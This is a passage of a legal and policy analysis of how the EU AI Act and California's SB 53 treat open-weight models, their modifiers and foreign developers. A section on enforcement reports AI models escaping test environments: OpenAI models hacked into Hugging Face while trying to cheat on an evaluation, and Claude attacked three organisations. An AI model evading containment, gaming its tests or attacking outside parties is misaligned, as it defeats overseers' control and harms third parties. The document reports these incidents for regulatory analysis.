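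The fallback figures are much stricter. Someone modifying a model like DeepSeek-V3 could do about 33 times as much training before becoming a provider if the original developer had published the model's training compute, or the figures needed to estimate it.

### Two versions of Llama

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the threshold for a modifier to become a provider is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A law firm that fine-tuned the model on one billion tokens of contracts would use 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/15,600 of the original compute. The firm would not become a provider and would have none of the Act's duties for model developers.

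If a company trains the same model on six trillion tokens of scientific papers and code, it uses about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to make it the provider of the new version. Because the original model is above the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission presumes that the new one has high-impact capabilities too. The company must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that counts as the provider of a model it modified needs technical documentation only for the modification. Its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. The Commission mentions no similar limit on the safety duties.

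The law firm DLA Piper points out that these new providers don't get the grace period for models already on the market in August 2025. The company would therefore have to comply immediately, while Meta has until August 2027 for the original.

If the original were an ordinary model such as DeepSeek-V3, a company that modified it would usually have only the ordinary duties. The open-source relief would depend on how the company released its own version. A company that turned an MIT-licensed model into a closed product would owe documentation that the original developer didn't.

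The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the threshold at first and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". Eight months later, at least one company appeared to have passed the threshold.

### Cursor's models built on Kimi

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026, and users soon spotted references to Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company then confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial partnership.

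Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of further training for Kimi K2.5. Cursor first trained the model on a large dataset of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in an environment that imitated real sessions with its product.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Kimi, and the rest from Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times the original compute, or nine times the Commission's threshold. Cursor would still exceed the threshold even if Robinson's figure were well off. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, Cursor is probably the model's provider, and the open-source relief wouldn't apply because the model is proprietary.

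The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, from its definition of general-purpose models. This exclusion probably doesn't cover Composer 2. Cursor could argue that it does because the model specialises in coding, but Composer 2 also answers questions, draws up plans and searches the web.

Total compute also matters, because a company can start with an ordinary open-weight model and end up with a systemic-risk one. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a company blog post, lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for the original model, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, the total was about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Kimi's share counts because Cursor started from its weights.

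This estimate is too rough to settle Composer 2's status. If Kimi's share were 30%, the total would fall just below the threshold. The token count may leave out some of Moonshot's later training, which would raise the total. Robinson's figure may include failed experiments, which the Commission doesn't count. Cursor has the records to do the calculation properly, and will have had to repeat it for Composer 2.5, which, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, also started from Kimi K2.5.

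On these figures, Composer 2 used about an eighth of the compute needed to reach California's threshold. SB 53 would be harder to apply to a larger project of the same kind.

### Whose compute counts under SB 53

SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, includes in a model's total compute both the original training run and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." A lightly fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is therefore still a frontier model.

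The duties, however, fall on frontier developers, a term that covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least the required amount of computing power to train the model.

This condition exempts ordinary fine-tuners. If a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22, the result is a frontier model, but the start-up itself used only a ten-thousandth of the required compute. It therefore isn't a frontier developer and doesn't have to publish a transparency report or report incidents, whatever its revenue.

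The text is less certain for a company that trains heavily on someone else's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 6 × 10^25. The combined total is 1.3 × 10^26, which makes the second company's version a frontier model. There are two ways to read the second company's position:

- **Only its own compute counts.** The statute refers to what "the person has used", and the second company used 6 × 10^25. Neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for a model that is over the threshold.
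- **The original compute counts too.** The person's compute has to meet the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those include the original training run. The second company could then be a frontier developer. The instruction to courts to interpret SB 53 liberally supports this reading.

The first reading seems better. Under the second, the original developer's 2 × 10^26 operations could also count toward the start-up's total, so the start-up could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a model for an afternoon with 10^22 operations of its own. The text does not distinguish heavy modifiers from light ones, whereas SB 1047 set a specific amount of fine-tuning at which responsibility moved. A company that used more than 10^26 operations of its own on someone else's model would be covered under either reading.

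SB 53 also calls for a transparency report on a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and it doesn't require that model to be the developer's own. A company that is already a frontier developer because of its other work would therefore have to publish a report if it substantially modified a rival's open-weight frontier model and released the result, but a start-up that isn't a frontier developer could make and release the same changes without one.

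The original developer doesn't have to produce a report for versions that other people release. It must still report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but the statute leaves unclear whether a model remains "its" after someone else has retrained it. A copy with a few altered refusals probably does, but this is much more doubtful for a version like Composer 2, which received three times as much additional training as the original model.

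### Cheap changes with large effects

Both laws identify modifiers mainly by how much compute they use, but removing a model's safeguards takes very little. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. The EU threshold is more than thirty times that share.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 200,000 tokens, the figure California's legislative staff drew from OpenAI's guidance, would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The modifier would have to use about 26 million times as much compute to become a provider.

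Merging or compressing models also takes little or no training. If someone merges two fine-tuned models, the Commission's guidelines don't make clear whether other people's earlier fine-tuning counts as part of the modification. They also don't explain what happens when several companies modify a model in turn. Four companies could each add 30% of the original compute without any of them crossing the threshold, although the final model would have more than twice the original's training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces some of this uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model, which leaves it unclear whether certain modified models are regulated at all.

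The Commission leaves responsibility for small changes with the original developer. It explains that the developer of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above the threshold. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as the removal of safeguards, and deal with them before release. This division of responsibility is sensible for systemic-risk models, because their developers already have to assess and reduce such risks. It doesn't help with ordinary models, whose developers have no such duty. It also gives the AI Office no obvious way to act against a person who strips the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and publishes the result.

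The AI Office might still be able to argue that someone who removes a model's safeguards becomes a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and removing safeguards could significantly change its systemic risk. DLA Piper's lawyers report that they have seen fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly change what open-weight models can do, and they think a modifier could become a provider well before using a third of the original compute. But the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A hobbyist who uploads a model without its safeguards may therefore be outside the Act, however much the model has changed.

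### Other ways to draw the line

One alternative is to measure how much a model has changed by testing it before and after modification, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. Their preferred method scores both versions on several broad capabilities and adds up the differences. They leave policymakers to decide how large the total must be for the modified version to count as a new model.

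This would catch a small fine-tune that made a model much more capable, but it could miss the removal of safeguards, because a model that stops refusing dangerous requests may have the same capabilities as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest measuring propensities too, but leave that for future work.

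In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold and adding a check on whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. They also propose a database of models and modifications. With such a database, users would not have had to discover the origins of Composer 2 themselves. Small firms would get simpler ways to comply but would remain liable for harm.

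Williams and colleagues' proposal best fits the problem of safeguards. People who modify an already regulated model would have duties if they knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards, or if there were other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large amount of additional compute. The proposal suggests an initial compute threshold for modifiers of perhaps 10% of the one for original developers, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Modifiers with duties would have to register and show either that they hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with it.

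They don't want governments to impose these duties yet. They recommend voluntary guidance and rules for original developers first, followed by duties for modifiers if modified models turn out to cause enough harm. In March 2025, they found verifiable cases of such harm "surprisingly scarce", though they thought this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

Another reason for caution is that wider rules would burden people who use open models for ordinary purposes. Those who modify models range from individuals and university researchers to multinational companies, and compliance costs would be hardest on the smallest. Some would stop modifying models, others would ignore the rules, and a regulator would struggle to monitor them all.

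This is a strong objection to simply lowering the compute threshold. At 1% of the original compute, the EU rule would cover anyone who trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 156 billion tokens, but it would still miss someone who removed the safeguards by training on 200,000 tokens. A threshold low enough to cover that person would also cover the law firm that trained the model on its contracts.

The objection is weaker against a rule about knowingly removing safeguards, because most people who fine-tune a model have no reason to do that. The rule would also spare people who weaken safeguards by accident while training a model on harmless data. It would do little about criminals, who wouldn't register, but it would reach companies that publish models stripped of safeguards under their own names. The original developer often can't stop those companies through its licence. Chae and colleagues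 found that 307 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which place almost no restrictions on use.

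## Enforcement so far and the reach over developers abroad

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which release many of the strongest open-weight models, are all based in China. The EU AI Act expressly covers developers outside the EU. SB 53 has no clause about location, so California would have to show that a foreign developer has enough connection to the state. By early December 2026, the European Commission had sent developers questions under the AI Act but announced no fines, and California didn't appear to have taken anyone to court under SB 53.

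### Entering the EU market by uploading a file

The Act's rules for models apply to a developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lists several ways of doing this, including uploading a model to a public repository for direct download, selling access through an API, and copying the model onto a customer's own machines. A free model also counts if the developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

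The developer is the provider even if another company hosts the file. When Moonshot uploads weights to Hugging Face, Moonshot has the provider's duties.

A laboratory with no European staff or customers could argue that it never offered its model to Europeans, even if they could download it. The Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its general guide to EU product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Under the Blue Guide, an online offer counts only if the seller directs it at people in the EU, and their being able to open the website isn't enough. This argument might help a small laboratory that publishes weights and sells nothing, but it would be weak for a company that also sells API access to European customers.

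A model can also enter the EU inside someone else's product. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing supplies a model only to a company in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and treats the laboratory as the model's provider. The laboratory can avoid this only if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way".

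| Situation | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A laboratory in Beijing uploads weights for download in the EU | The laboratory |
| The laboratory supplies a company in Singapore, which sells a product containing the model in the EU | The laboratory |
| The same, but the laboratory has clearly excluded all EU distribution and use | The company in Singapore |
| A company retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute and releases it in the EU | That company, for the new version |

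These rules also apply to large European companies that build on Chinese models. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business to put Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, into Siemens's product-management software, according to 虎嗅网. Siemens would normally be the provider of the resulting system and Alibaba the provider of the model, unless Siemens retrained the model heavily.

### Licences that shut out the EU

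Meta's Llama 4 licence excludes the EU only in part, so the models can still reach users there. Its acceptable use policy withholds rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the models, so a company in Texas can build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app to customers in Italy.

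Meta's policy probably isn't a full exclusion in the Commission's sense. To stop being the provider, a developer has to rule out the model's integration into systems meant for the EU market, which Meta's policy allows. Meta would therefore probably still be the provider of the model inside the Texan app. If Meta put the model into one of its own products in the EU, the model would be on the market there whatever the licence's terms for other companies.

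Tencent went further with HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model that generates video. Its licence doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and forbids using the model or its outputs there. These terms are much closer to what the Commission describes.

If a developer fully excludes the EU, its duties pass to whoever sells a product containing the model there. That company would need to document how someone else trained and tested the model, and to publish a summary of training data it may never have seen. If the model posed systemic risk, the company would have the safety duties too. A company that becomes a provider by retraining a model has to document only its own changes. The guidelines set no such limit for a company that takes on the duties because the developer excluded the EU, so most companies in that position would be better off using a different model.

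Excluding the EU in a licence doesn't stop Europeans from downloading the model. The guidelines leave unclear whether a developer has excluded the EU clearly enough if its download page remains open to Europeans. A developer that also blocked European visitors from its official pages would have a stronger case, though Europeans would still get copies from other people.

### Representatives nobody can look up

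A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The open-source exemption removes this duty for qualifying models without systemic risk. As a result, the AI Office has no contact in the EU for small foreign laboratories, which would be the hardest to reach by other means.

It isn't publicly known which Chinese open-weight developers have appointed a representative. The Act requires the representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request, but doesn't require the developer to announce the appointment. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm Prighter represents model developers in the EU, says that the supervisory approach was very cooperative until August 2026, and that the AI Office now expects developers to have a representative and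 their documentation ready.

Failing to appoint a representative would be a simple violation for the AI Office to prove, since it involves no judgement about the model's safety. Making a company with no presence in Europe appoint one would be harder.

### The Commission's powers since August

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. It can demand documents, test models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

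For small laboratories, the maximum fine is €15 million, because 3% of turnover exceeds that figure only when turnover is above €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of it. On paper, a small company that publishes weights is therefore far more exposed to penalties under the AI Act than under SB 53, which imposes no civil penalty on a frontier developer of that size for failing to publish or report.

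A company with no bank account, office or customers in the EU could ignore a fine from the Commission for a long time. A company that earns money in the EU has more to lose, because the Commission can order it to stop offering the model there. Such an order could end API sales and official downloads, but it wouldn't remove copies that people already have.

The Commission also has few people for the work. Just before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

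### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the fullest public account, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief.

The requests covered two subjects. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen didn't name these developers or say how many there were. She said the Commission hadn't written to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

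The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

The names of the recipients in that round are not public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Some of the recipients probably still publish weights, because the open-source exemption doesn't remove the duties on copyright policy and training-data summaries. The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies, which is more than its list of Code of Practice signatories contains, so it must have contacted some that hadn't signed. Several of the best-known non-signatories release open weights.

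The question about monitoring would be awkward for open-weight developers because they can't observe downloaded copies, but saying so wouldn't in itself show a violation.

The AI Office called these simple requests. If a company doesn't answer one, the Commission can send a second, stronger request and fine the company for ignoring that. The Commission hasn't announced any such fine, and it is unknown whether every recipient replied. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models. The reporting channel could help with open-weight models, because those companies may notice missing documentation before a regulator does.

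### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies known by name to have faced questions from the Commission, both over incidents with models they were running themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Stan reported that the models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

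By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the cases as the first test of how far the Act reaches. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

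According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, so it had not found that either company had broken the Act.

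When the requests became public, lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Both incidents happened during tests. The companies hadn't planned to test on Hugging Face's live systems, but OpenAI's models ended up there.

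The Act may also apply to a model before its release. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main pre-training run, and it expects developers to assess systemic risks throughout. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they have never released it. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it internally for work essential to a service for other people.

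This dispute matters more for developers that publish weights, because they have to do most of their safety work before release. If the research exemption covered all of that work, the AI Office could punish careless testing only after the weights were public. The developer would still have to notify the Commission in advance that a model would cross the compute threshold, but notification is a much weaker safeguard than a duty to test properly.

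The public cases so far concern closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic were running the models that misbehaved, had records of what happened and disclosed it. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear of a similar incident with a downloaded copy. Enforcement prompted by incidents will therefore tend to involve closed developers, even under rules that apply equally to both, so the cases so far don't show that the Commission treats open-weight developers more gently.

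Several civil society groups want the AI Office to rely less on what developers disclose. Uuk describes an open letter in which the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to escalate as far as fines and removal from the market. Independent checks would suit open-weight models well, since the AI Office could download and test them without asking anyone.

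### Who has signed the Code of Practice

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice. Meta had refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The page doesn't explain the difference from the earlier number.

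Many of these companies publish weights for at least some of their models. They include Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Meta and Nvidia aren't on the list.

Commentators sometimes confuse this Code with a newer one on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which helps companies meet the Act's separate transparency rules in Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by early August 2026, according to 虎嗅网. Meta was among them, but the Chinese model developers were not. The only Chinese company 虎嗅网 found on the list was the computer maker Lenovo.

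| Developer | Publishes weights | Code of Practice for models | Code on labelling AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | For some models | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | No | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | For some models | Refused | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Yes | Not on the list | Absent |

A headline about Chinese developers missing from the "transparency code" is therefore not evidence of whether they accept the rules for models, although they are missing from both lists.

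Both codes are voluntary, but a developer that hasn't signed the Code of Practice must show the AI Office by other means that it complies, and the European Commission must then judge whether those means are adequate. For the first year, until August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

The list separates Chinese developers from Western ones more than it separates open developers from closed ones, although Meta and Nvidia are large exceptions. 虎嗅网 suggests that Chinese companies face competing demands from two governments, because committing more closely to the EU market could conflict with Chinese limits on exporting frontier models. That may be part of the reason, but it is a guess, and it doesn't explain why these companies already publish their weights worldwide.

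### Training-data summaries and what Hugging Face shows

Euractiv reports that many developers have published only thin training-data summaries or none. The deadline for older models, though, is August 2027. The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open-weight language model, set a good example by publishing an EU summary alongside the weights. But no public list shows which of the larger open-weight developers have done the same, and Virkkunen didn't name those that hadn't.

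In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) of the University of Passau tried to measure the Act's wider effect on people who publish models. They collected the records of every public repository on Hugging Face created up to 2 September 2026, one month after the Commission's powers began. They searched the documentation pages (called cards), discussions and developers' notes on changes for the Act's name, abbreviation or number. Two people then classified each match by hand and removed false ones, many of which came from a language whose code is "aia".

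Of about 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Of the about 2 million cards for models, 1,012 (about 0.05%) did. Only 41 discussions and 132 change notes mentioned it.

Most of the model cards that mentioned the Act contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some developers claimed to comply, and others told users in the EU that compliance was up to them. Few explained how they had met any particular duty. In nine cards, developers argued that all or part of the Act didn't apply. One of them treated 10^23 FLOP as a threshold in the Act itself, although it is only an indicator in the Commission's guidelines.

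The discussions included 15 complaints about alleged violations. Ten came from a single user, whom others reported for spam in three cases. So the public is doing little on Hugging Face to support the AI Office's enforcement.

One discussion shows the Act affecting a well-known open-weight release. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, said they had deprecated them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements".

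The overall figure is a poor measure of compliance. Most of the repositories hold small models, altered copies, datasets or demonstrations whose owners have no duties under the model rules. A developer can also comply without naming the Act in a card, or publish its documents on its own website. The researchers left out records that weren't in English, so they could have missed some Chinese ones. The study does establish that an ordinary user browsing Hugging Face will almost never learn from a model's card whether or how the Act applies to it.

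Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think that some developers may be silent because they rely on the open-source exemption. They doubt that all of these developers qualify, citing earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence. Chae and colleagues found that the most popular models declare one more often. A developer that publishes weights without a licence can't claim the exemption, because nobody else has the right to use or redistribute the model.

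### What would tie a foreign developer to California

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the models it has trained and, unlike New York's law, doesn't require a link to the state. Read literally, the definition would include a laboratory in Hangzhou that had never dealt with an American.

A court would probably read SB 53 more narrowly than its literal text. The California Supreme Court presumes that state laws don't apply to conduct outside California unless the Legislature clearly intended them to, a rule it applied in *Sullivan v. Oracle* in 2011. The state would therefore need to point to conduct in California. Training a model there would be enough, and supplying it to customers there probably would be too, because the duty to publish a transparency report depends on deployment.

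The court would also need jurisdiction over the company. Under the US Constitution, a foreign company generally has to have dealt with the state deliberately, and the case has to relate to those dealings. Some links are much stronger than others:

- An office, staff or servers in California would be the strongest link, especially if they were involved in developing or selling the model.
- Paid API accounts held by Californian customers would also be good evidence, since the developer takes their money and knows where they are.
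- A licence agreement with a Californian company would help in a case about the licensed model. Moonshot's commercial partnership with Cursor, which is based in San Francisco, is a link of this kind.
- Uploading weights to a site that Californians can visit would be the weakest link, because the developer may not know that anyone in the state has downloaded them.

A recent ruling makes jurisdiction over online companies easier to establish. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a shopper there to sue a Canadian company that had put tracking software on his phone. Shopify argued that it treated Californians like everyone else, but the court held that jurisdiction didn't require singling them out. But Shopify had knowingly taken data from a device in the state, which is much more than a developer does by uploading weights to someone else's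 website and collecting nothing from the people who download them.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models were already widespread across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. California could therefore be confident that companies in the state were running a model without being able to link any of them to its developer. The committee also found that Chinese developers had begun to make money from the dependence their free models create. The more they sell to American customers, the easier it will be for a court to find such a link.

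Winning a case against a Chinese developer wouldn't guarantee payment. Courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties, so California couldn't expect a Chinese court to collect one. The state would need to find the developer's property in the United States or money that American companies owed it. That would be much easier with Alibaba, whose cloud business operates data centres in Silicon Valley, than with a start-up whose assets are all in Beijing.

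A foreign developer that keeps its weights closed may comply with SB 53 to protect its business with Californian customers. California has less leverage over a developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing, because that developer has no business in the state to protect.

### California's record

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of SB 53 because it was serious, public and carried out by a Californian company's models. But it seems to fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

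Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or more than $1 billion in property damage, and nothing reported about the break-in comes close to that.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models got round its controls by exploiting a software flaw, which isn't obviously deception of OpenAI. The category also excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but this may not help OpenAI, because a test of hacking ability isn't necessarily designed to make a model escape. On the public facts, OpenAI's argument that it owed California no report was reasonable but not certain.

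The result was different in the EU, which OpenAI notified of the break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The Code of Practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, with no minimum for injuries or dollar losses.

As of early December 2026, the California Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53. A lawsuit would be public, but an investigation need not be, so the state may have made undisclosed inquiries. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will contain only anonymised and combined information. Readers may therefore still be unable to tell whether any incident involved an open-weight model.

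Anyone can check whether a developer has posted a safety framework or a transparency report, but outsiders often can't tell whether the law required it to, because that depends on training compute and revenue. If a Chinese laboratory posts no report under SB 53, it may be ignoring the law, or it may never have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

### Proposals to change SB 53, and federal pre-emption

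Two possible changes to SB 53 would affect open-weight developers. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on revising the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Neither change would by itself solve the problems with developers abroad. To address those, the Legislature could copy New York's wording on models that people deploy or operate in the state, or require foreign developers to name a representative, as the EU does. Covering incidents like the Hugging Face break-in would take a further amendment, because the Department is reviewing who and what the law covers, not which incidents developers must report.

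Congress could override SB 53, a step known as pre-emption, and some members have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked for a proposal for a national law that would override many of them.

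An executive order can't repeal a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, and SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, which Uuk links partly to voters' worries about AI. Their victory probably makes Congress less likely to pass a bill that removes state safety laws without replacing them. A federal law with its own safety duties could still replace them, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

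SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services allow developers to follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's, if the federal rules are at least as strict. It has no similar provision for transparency reports or safety frameworks. If Congress replaced the whole law, it would have to decide whether to keep California's equal treatment of open and closed models, and American developers of open-weight models could ask for an exemption, which SB 53 does not give them.

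## Current open-weight releases taken through both laws

This section applies both laws to six releases: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Amazon's Ergo, Mistral Large 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. None is likely to have crossed California's compute threshold. In the EU, Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably a systemic-risk model, while gpt-oss-120b and Apertus 1.5 almost certainly aren't. The EU status of the other three depends on figures that a search in early December 2026 didn't find.

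### Estimating the compute

The usual formula uses a model's active parameters and training tokens, but the search found both figures only for Apertus. The estimates below for Kimi, DeepSeek and Ergo assume between 15.5 trillion and 36 trillion training tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for the earlier Kimi K2, according to jianyuh's *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), and 36 trillion comes from one of the European Commission's worked examples.

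Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so its total training compute includes all the compute used to train K3. K3 uses 104.2 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters on each token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many tokens, chips or chip-hours the main training run took, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, that run took about 6 × 104.2 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25. If it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the run took about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

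Even at the low end, later training had to add only 3% to take K3.1 Pro over the threshold. Some of that training may not count, because the Commission excludes the training of parent models in distillation. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, says Moonshot made K3 by training nine teacher models and distilling them into one. But K3.1 Pro's own reinforcement learning does count, and Moonshot describes it as large-scale, so the model is probably above 10^25.

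Moonshot could contest systemic-risk status by arguing that K3.1 Pro isn't among the most advanced models, but its own benchmark results would make that difficult. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A comparison by Amazon (2026) gives Moonshot's argument some support, because K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% on a related science test, compared with 67.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

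DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, fewer than half as many as K3. Under the assumed token range, its training compute would be 4.6 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would reach the EU threshold at about 34 trillion tokens.

Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). The best comparison is Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with the same number of active parameters, which NVIDIA (2026) trained on about 20 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens takes about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If Amazon used a similar amount of text, Ergo's main training run was about a third below the EU threshold, though synthetic data and reinforcement learning could have raised the total to the threshold.

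Amazon's comparison lists Mistral Large 4 as an open-weight model, but the search found no size, token count or licence for it. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens reaches the EU threshold at about 83 billion active parameters and the Californian one at about 833 billion. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models over the EU threshold includes the earlier Mistral Large 2, so Large 4 may also exceed it.

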